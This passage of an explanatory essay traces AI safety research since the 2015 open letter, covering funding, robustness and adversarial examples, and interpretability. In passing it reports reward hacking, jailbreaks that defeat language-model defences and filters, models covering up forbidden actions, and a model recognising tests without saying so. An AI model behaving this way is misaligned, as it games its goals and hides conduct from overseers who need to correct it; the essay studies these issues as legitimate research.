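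Programmers often specify the wrong requirement, so an engineer with no interest in superintelligence has reason to study the problem. A safety advocate worries about the same mistake in a much more capable system, which would find more ways to satisfy the wrong requirement and might take control of its own reward signal.

The paper also made the long-term list easy to accept. Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely nonnegligible" to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. This is a good argument for a small budget, but it does not help anyone decide whether a large one is justified. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand and someone who thinks it is one in two can agree to spend a few million dollars, but they would probably disagree about spending a tenth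 of all AI funding.

The two lists also differ in places. One long-term problem, which has little to do with making a car safer, is that it is hard for an AI to verify its own successor. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system strong enough to be useful cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is trustworthy.

### The doubters who signed

In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). One of the panel's subgroups reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design ever better successors. The subgroup still wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do.

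Horvitz and Selman both signed the 2015 letter. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the press and draw attention to near-term problems. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and was a job for "a few people." He also doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, because there might be fundamental computational barriers. That doubt has since proved wrong, at least for mathematics.

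Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, also signed the open letter. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) argued in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. They still wanted some scholars to study loss of control, even if the risk was very small and distant. But they considered five nearer risks more important to work on: software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that take instructions too literally, awkward handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth.

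Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed too. In the blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander (2015) quoted LeCun as saying that an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, but that people should still think about it and design precautions. In Alexander's joking summary, both skeptics and believers wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, without any panic or bans on research. He thought the real disagreement was over when to start preparing.

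The signatories of the 2015 open letter were allies, but they disagreed more than that alliance suggests. Galef (2015) reports in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* that the three scientists emphasized on the radio how much they agreed. But in 2016 two signatories argued in public. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had asked leading AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 answers. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

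Stuart Russell was among those who had answered "more than 25 years." In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. A catastrophe can be decades away and still be worth working to prevent now, as with climate change. Russell and Etzioni could therefore agree on the date and sign the same letter while disagreeing about what the date implied.

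The shared opposition to bans did not last. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

### What Musk's money bought

Elon Musk, who had also signed the letter, pledged $10 million within days. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, said most of the money would go to technical AI research. Musk explained the gift by pointing to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He also spoke of scenarios in which human civilization never recovers. Selman had said the letter was meant to reduce that kind of fear, but the signatures of doubters like him had helped persuade Musk, who felt it strongly, to give the money.

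*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the first round of grants in July. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million. Musk's part of the round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, added $1,186,000 so the institute could fund more of the good proposals. The average grant was a little over $190,000.

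The grants covered much of what the letter's different supporters wanted. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other grants went to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University for robots that explain their decisions, Heather Roff for work on human control of weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford University for a study of the economy. Dietterich got a grant for AI systems that notice situations their designers never anticipated, which he called the "unknown unknowns." That project suited both camps because a delivery robot and a superintelligence can both encounter such situations.

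Open Philanthropy liked this breadth because it thought nobody could yet tell which research would matter once AI became dangerous. Its own tentative favourites included transparency and "robustness to context changes." But it noticed that the round had funded rather little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. It also suspected that small budgets had put off some strong applicants. The shortage of deep learning work turned out to be a serious gap, because almost every AI system the two camps now argue about is a large neural network.

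The institute had planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas looked most promising. In 2018, it gave about $2 million to ten projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence. These grants reflected the safety advocates' rationale much more closely than the letter had.

### From speculation to cleaning robots

Dario Amodei, then a machine-learning researcher, had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 applications. A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took the letter's strategy further. The group came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and described five research problems using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

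- avoiding side effects, such as knocking over a vase on the way to a spill
- avoiding reward hacking, such as covering a mess so that the robot's camera no longer sees it
- scalable oversight, or training the robot well when people can check its work only occasionally
- safe exploration, or learning to mop without trying a wet mop on an electrical socket
- distributional shift, or coping with a factory floor after training in an office

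The five problems depend on where the design goes wrong, not on how intelligent the robot is. Readers could therefore take up any of them without an opinion on superintelligence, which mattered in 2016. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching four White House symposia on AI where researchers kept insisting that people should discuss only short-term issues. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, said that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to ground the discussion in real machine-learning research.

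Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe thought the list was still not grounded in real failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they took three of the five problems and looked for a deployed system that fitted each one. For safe exploration, they chose cars that companies were testing on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and its operator was looking at a phone. Uber managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards to catch inattention, but they rarely did. US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture."

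In a 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but relied on it too much to react. Oversight also failed at a Houston cancer centre, which spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an important new cancer drug based on results from just 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung-cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. When the centre ended the project, no physician had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

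Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should start from real accidents and consult the people a system affects, because they trace the accidents mostly to organizations and to how people used the safety features. Their cases support this, but they chose each case to illustrate a point, and the technical failures mattered too. If the car had recognized the pedestrian, it might have stopped even with a distracted operator. Dietterich and Horvitz had already listed the handover problem in 2015, citing airline pilots who misunderstood their situation when they took over from an autopilot, but it was not one of the five problems on the 2016 list.

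The objection has continued. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), from a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, criticizes the dominance of technology-centred approaches to AI safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that organizations need senior safety staff, incentives for habitual critics, and honest reviews after near misses. These proposals would not help much with a system that hides its aims, but they cost less than building a new research field, and both camps could support them.

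### One altered picture, two explanations

The largest body of robustness research grew out of a discovery that predates the letter. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In the most famous case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence and an altered copy "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

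To a computer, a picture *x* is a list of numbers. Let *y* be the correct label, *f* the network, and *L* the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Let *δ* be a list of changes, one for each number in the picture, and *ε* the largest change allowed to any one number. The worst-case loss is then

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over every *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for all *i*.

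Ordinary testing measures the loss on the original pictures. Worst-case testing measures it on the most damaging picture within the limit.

A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A common test lets each number change by up to *ε* = 8, about 3% of the range. A very simple classifier might add up evidence into a score and answer "cat" if the score is above zero. In this example, a picture of a cat scores 0.5, and changing any one number by 8 moves the score by 0.0003. If all 3,072 changes lower the score, it falls by about 0.92, to −0.42, and the classifier no longer answers "cat." If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.017 (0.0003 × √3,072).

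If the classifier converts scores into probabilities with the standard logistic formula, the worst case lowers the probability of "cat" from 62% to 40%. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.47 to 0.93. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail badly in the worst case.

Marcus took such failures as evidence that neural networks do not understand what they classify. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that the patterns the networks learn are more superficial than they first appear. On this view, a high test score shows much less ability than people think.

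Safety advocates worry more that a truly capable system can still fail in ways nobody predicts. They also worry about failures that involve no human attacker. Developers often train one AI system to maximize a score that another learned model assigns, which in effect makes the first system search for inputs that the scoring model gets wrong. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) lists this among its reasons for robustness research.

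*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports an experiment that partly supports each side. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures just looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on them classified 63% of normal test pictures correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that really do help to predict what is in a photograph. The first network had learned those patterns, so it was more than a collection of flukes. Marcus was still right that it does not see as people do, because people do not see the patterns it used.

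*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Safety advocates fear this kind of hidden weakness in a superhuman system. Yet Russell, who is one of them, told the Financial Times in 2023 that people had been too quick to credit machines with superhuman intelligence, a point a skeptic could also have made.

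### A score that was easy to compare

The limit *ε* made research convenient because everyone could use the same pictures and the same limit, and report the share of pictures that a network still classified correctly in the worst case. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, ranks defences this way. With the small pictures and the limit of 8 from the example above, an ordinary network scores about 0%, and a well-known 2017 defence by Aleksander Madry and colleagues scores about 44%. The record reached about 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

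Even these numbers can overstate a defence's strength, because testers may fail to find the worst change. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the test was worth so much effort. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) compares research on adversarial examples to a game whose rules set what an attacker may do. They argued that most papers on defences used rules that matched no specific security problem. Someone who uploads a pirated film, for example, needs it to stay watchable but doesn't have to keep every pixel within 3% of the original. Gilmer and colleagues asked, as "the bare minimum," that researchers who claim a security purpose give at least one realistic example for their rules.

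In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues, several of whom had built well-known attacks or defences, gave three reasons to study robustness: to stop real attackers, to learn how badly a system can fail, and to measure progress toward human abilities. Gilmer's objection applies mainly to the first. Safety advocates tend to care about the second, and Marcus's argument is about the third. Researchers could use the same score for all three purposes, so they did not have to say which one they had in mind.

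The fairest way to judge this research is by whether higher robustness scores brought each camp closer to what it wanted. They mostly did not for skeptics, who wanted systems that work reliably outside the laboratory. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes carried over very little to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped more.

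The score is also a poor measure of human-like vision near the top of its range. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 74% record, found that people would get only about 90%, because some changes within the limit alter a small picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

Safety advocates got somewhat more, because the work trained many researchers to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. This became useful when people started tricking language models into giving dangerous help. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. But the field had become better at testing defences than at building them. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that progress was slow even on the "toy"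 problem of defending against small changes to pictures. It warns that another decade of work might achieve little, because with language models researchers can no longer state exactly what counts as a successful attack.

Practical protection has improved in other ways. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs had cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to about 4%. Outside testers later got past the filters in a public trial, but it took considerable effort. The filters resemble the monitoring that engineers add to other critical systems, and they came out of work on specific kinds of misuse.

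The charge of distortion is therefore largely right about skeptics and partly right about safety advocates, though nobody in either camp seems to have planned it. A shared limit lets reviewers compare two papers in seconds, while a realistic test of a hospital or a factory takes months and produces numbers that other researchers can't compare with their own. Defenders of the limit can fairly argue for keeping the test, because a field should solve its easiest problem first and failure there was a useful warning, but those reasons don't justify making it the main goal for so long.

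### Eleven federal projects

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a programme it had designed with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, which it classified under potential risks from advanced AI.

The call's language fits the concerns of both camps. Applicants had to consider extreme events, changing conditions and "unknown unknowns," the phrase Dietterich had used in 2015. The call also mentions reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and systems that end up "competently achieving unintended objectives." This phrase describes both a central fear of safety advocates and the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner equally well.

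The strict rules addressed several earlier complaints. Each team had to state in plain English what safety meant for its system, list the assumptions about the environment that the claim depended on, and test the result. The larger projects had to experiment on an actual system. NSF would not fund work that made systems safer only by making them more accurate. It also excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries," which ruled out much of the research on adversarial examples.

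Later that year, NSF announced 11 projects that would share $10.9 million. Judging by NSF's summaries, eight are about robots, vehicles, power systems or the learning and control methods such machines use. A Princeton team would build a supervisor that monitors a self-driving car or home robot and steps in when necessary. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would test power systems under rare events, and one at the University of Virginia would look for realistic situations in which self-driving software fails.

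Only Harvard's project, which seeks mathematical guarantees and fail-safes for generative AI such as ChatGPT, "near and long term," mentions the long term at all. A project at UCLA and the University of Illinois also studies systems that generate sequences, and one of its goals is alignment with human values. The University of Wisconsin's project, on detecting data unlike anything in training, could be useful for almost any AI system. So two or three of the 11 projects (18% to 27%) relate fairly directly to the funder's stated concern.

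Open Philanthropy supplied 25% of the planned budget, so it arguably got about what it paid for. But a private funder usually joins a government programme to influence how the government spends its money, and by that standard the result is disappointing. Judging by the count may also be too harsh, since Open Philanthropy had wanted a broad range of research in 2015. Research on robots might produce methods that work elsewhere.

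One of the University of Pennsylvania's projects shows why that is uncertain. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a plan to test a four-legged robot on search-and-rescue tasks over unpredictable ground. Nikolai Matni, who leads the project, explains that the robot learns much more from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on a flat floor. The team wants to measure which data are most useful for safety and use them in the next design, and Matni is "okay with losing a few robots" to get a reliable one.

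This is sensible engineering, and it gives skeptics what they want, a machine that improves by working in the real world. To safety advocates, it works only while failures do little damage. If a system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct the design afterward. Parnas had made the same point about a missile shield that its builders could not test in a real war.

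The call had its second and last deadline in January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. In February 2025, researchers from the programme met a wider group of AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025) write in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that the need for safe robots and control systems prompted the programme. They say safety matters just as much when people talk to chatbots or doctors receive treatment advice, but is less well defined there and depends on context. They proposed a broader research agenda that includes these uses.

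That same month, Open Philanthropy on its own invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas it had chosen, and planned to grant about $40 million. Defence against adversaries, which the NSF programme had left out, returned to the federal agenda in 2026 as part of AI Forge, a national security research programme.

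## Interpretability and the meaning of a model's written reasoning

Robustness tests show when a system fails. Two groups also wanted to know why a system produces a particular output, and both called the research they wanted interpretability. One group was concerned with people affected by a computer's prediction, such as a prisoner applying for parole. They wanted the prisoner to get a reason he could dispute, or officials to use a model simple enough to need no explanation. Safety advocates wanted to understand a system's internal workings well enough to find hidden aims. Since late 2024, language models have written out long passages of apparent reasoning before they answer, which seems at first to give both groups what they wanted.

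### Three rules instead of 130 factors

US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether the police will arrest someone again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, compared it with a model that a machine-learning program had found in records from Broward County, Florida. That model predicts an arrest within two years if the person

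- is a man aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. Neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who tested COMPAS on records from the same county in 2018, found that it was right about 65% of the time. But a defendant can check the three rules against his own file. If he is 24, has two prior offences, and a clerk has recorded his age as 23, he can see that the mistake changes the prediction. With COMPAS, he can't tell which entries matter. Rudin adds that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. (With 130 entries and independent errors, it would be about 73%.)

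Many researchers hoped to solve this by building a second model to explain the first. Rudin thinks this is a mistake. If the second model always matched the first, officials could use it instead. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person reading it doesn't know where. The two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history in a way that looks like dependence on race when a simple model is fitted to its scores.

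She proposed that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would make organizations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Rudin is a capability skeptic in that she doubts complicated models bring the extra accuracy expected of them. Her evidence is good for tables of meaningful entries, such as ages and arrests. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, and understanding the model helped her team find errors in the data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Her remedy is mostly unavailable for language models, because no short list of rules can translate a contract or write a program.

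### What DARPA paid for

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, designed its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built systems that explain themselves, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), David Gunning, who managed the programme, listed the questions a user should be able to ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

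DARPA was thinking of an analyst or a soldier who works with the system. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the goal as systems that such users can understand and "appropriately" trust. A prisoner who has lost a parole hearing might ask the same questions as these users, but he wants grounds for a different decision, while they want to know when to rely on the system.

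DARPA's call for proposals included a chart that showed accuracy falling as models became easier to explain. Rudin objected to the chart, which wasn't based on data and had no units on its axes. An applicant who believed it would try to explain a complicated model and never try a simple one. Her criticism seems fair for tables of data, but less so for the images and video that several of the teams worked on.

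One popular way to explain a network's answer about an image was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected the answer. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same map as before, so they can't have been explaining what the network had learned.

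The DARPA programme's findings were modest. Users preferred systems that explained themselves, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough, and reading them could take so much effort that performance got worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong. These findings are useful for understanding operators, but they offered little to critics who wanted decisions to be contestable. The programme therefore distorted those critics' demand, although DARPA had never promised to serve the people subject to the decisions.

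### Amodei's deadline

The safety advocates' version developed separately, inside AI companies. Chris Olah, who had worked on the 2016 list of safety problems, led early attempts to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, first at Google, then at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dario Amodei, his co-author on that list, became Anthropic's chief executive and in April 2025 made the best-known case for speeding up this research.

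Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers do not know why an AI system does what it does, because they train it instead of writing its rules. Training might produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and questioning the system would not reliably reveal it. Amodei admits that nobody had yet caught a model having deceptive or power-seeking thoughts in a realistic setting, and says he can sympathize both with people who find the theoretical arguments compelling and with people who find them laughable. Better interpretability would give both groups evidence to examine.

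Amodei's urgency comes from two forecasts. He thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. If both forecasts are right, the powerful systems will arrive at least three years before the MRI. He therefore asked for more researchers, for rules making companies disclose their safety practices, and for limits on chip exports to China that might gain a year or two. He also set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That is much earlier than he forecast for the full MRI, and he doesn't explain in the essay how much less the 2027 version would do.

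Amodei mentions contestable decisions once. Lenders can't use opaque models for mortgages where the law requires an explanation. Anthropic planned to sell interpretability, which would open up that market. The same month, it invested in Goodfire, a start-up that works only on interpretability.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of Amodei's optimism rested on one method. At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron or direction in that layer. Researchers had found single neurons in image networks that detected wheels or cars, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neurons for several concepts.

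Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network uses three concepts: bridges, invoices and Tuesdays. The network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for bridges, (−0.5, 0.87) for invoices and (−0.5, −0.87) for Tuesdays. A text that activates the invoice concept at strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.73). All three concepts affect the first neuron, so we can infer little from its value alone.

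A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the concepts. Its encoder scores the activations *x* against a list of features and turns every negative score into zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts the features over a huge number of passages to make this quantity small:

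‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of features with a score above zero)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges a price *λ* for each feature used. (Some versions charge for the size of the scores instead.)

If training has found the three directions, the invoice feature scores (−0.5)(−1) + (0.87)(1.73) = 2. The other two score −1 each, which becomes zero, so the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly from one feature. Four features that copied the positive and negative values of the two neurons would also rebuild them perfectly, but two of them would have to be active, and the extra penalty of *λ* pushes training toward features that match concepts instead.

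The method depends on concepts rarely occurring together. A text about both bridges and invoices, each at strength 2, produces (1, 1.73). Each of those features scores only 1, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), half the true size. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room, but they hold far more concepts. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

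The autoencoder's features come without descriptions, so researchers work out what each one means by reading the passages in which it scores highest. To do this for millions of features, they have an AI system write a description from such passages, then use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to unlabelled ones. A feature rates well if the predicted ranking of the passages matches the real one. Researchers can also strengthen a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

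These tests can support a description of one feature without showing that the whole list of features is good. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an extreme example in which almost every feature detects a particular pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features account for all the reconstruction. The average feature would still get an excellent score, so they recommend giving more weight to features that respond often.

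Low reconstruction error also doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features in its data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### A plain classifier does better

Google DeepMind's team published a practical test of sparse autoencoders in March 2025, a few weeks before Amodei's essay. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to catch a deceptive AI, they should already help with an easier task. They chose detecting harmful user requests.

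The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. Both methods used Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts were wrapped in jailbreaks, texts designed to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked the model to count the words. The most important test used prompts from other sources, jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

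On unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder to do better than the probe, because a probe can learn any accidental pattern in its training data, while a handful of meaningful features should exclude such patterns. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

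The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of its best features for separating the two sets of prompts was one that responded to question marks. The team fixed the data, which also helped the probe. Still, they cited the autoencoder's failure here, along with several others, in deciding to put less effort into basic research on the method.

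Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that even a perfect list of features might not beat a probe at sorting prompts. In that case, the result would count against using interpretability for this sort of task but would be little evidence about whether autoencoders find real concepts. Marks also argued that a probe used purely as a classifier isn't interpretability. I think the second point matters more for the two demands. A near-perfect probe is valuable to a company that needs a cheap alarm, but worthless to Rudin's prisoner because it gives no reason that anyone could dispute.

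But the probe needed thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests, and nobody has that many confirmed examples of a hidden aim. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders have a mixed record because they may be worse at acting on concepts researchers already know, but are good at finding ones nobody thought to look for.

### The field in late 2026

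Both leading company teams have since stopped aiming mainly to reverse-engineer a network fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move to problems where it could measure progress on a practical task. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic toward work that could affect safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic now has real model misbehaviour to investigate, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

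Anthropic's newer methods put activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description, rewarding accurate reconstruction. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model had recognized that it was in a test but its output did not mention this. This matters to safety advocates because a model that recognizes tests may behave differently outside them.

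Rudin's objection applies here too, because the description comes from a second model. Training rewarded descriptions that allowed a good reconstruction and did not directly reward truthful ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with independent methods. That is the right response, but it limits how many descriptions anyone can rely on.

Other researchers doubt that the second model was necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He blames weak tools and flaws in an old image network, and reports that with ordinary design improvements 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons are usually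 worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but help an auditor find behaviour that someone has hidden in a model.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The US government's AI Forge programme has an interpretability strand.

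Safety advocates have therefore got part of what they wanted. Auditors at one large company can sometimes find things that a model doesn't disclose, though they are far from able to certify that it has no hidden aims. People who wanted contestable decisions have got much less from this research. A method that reveals test awareness in a language model does not help a borrower work out what to change in an application. Rudin's alternative never depended mainly on research funding. The three rules already existed in 2018, but nobody was obliged to use them.

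### Puzzles that grow

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The text is in plain English, so anyone can read it without an autoencoder. However, it explains the answer only if it is related to how the model reached that answer.

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models might have seen the answers in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step, with a simulator to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers,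 stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, while reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began writing less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple team also read the reasoning text and found that on easy puzzles, models often reached the right answer early and then went on exploring wrong ones.

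Marcus welcomed the paper as confirmation of what he had argued for years. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was by Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author. It argued that the longest Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped deliberately and wrote that they were doing so. It also noted that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the Hanoi moves, models did well even with 15 disks. He later said that he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

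The criticism that some puzzles were impossible is correct and embarrassing for Apple, but it doesn't explain the main result, because models were already failing at river puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Output limits explain only part of the result. If a move takes ten tokens (pieces of text), a 64,000-token limit allows 6,400 moves, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, but accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten.

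A better objection is that even a small error rate compounds over a long list of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will finish seven disks (127 moves) without a mistake 53% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time, and ten disks less than 1% of the time. That looks like a collapse even though the model's method hasn't changed. This explanation fits the Hanoi results fairly well, but not the early failures on the river-crossing puzzle or the shrinking reasoning text.

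The paper has held up poorly as a forecast. Models have since helped to prove famous theorems, which takes much longer chains of reasoning than any of these puzzles. A model can also reach a right answer in a way that its text does not describe, and the paper mostly did not address this more basic issue.

### Planting a hint

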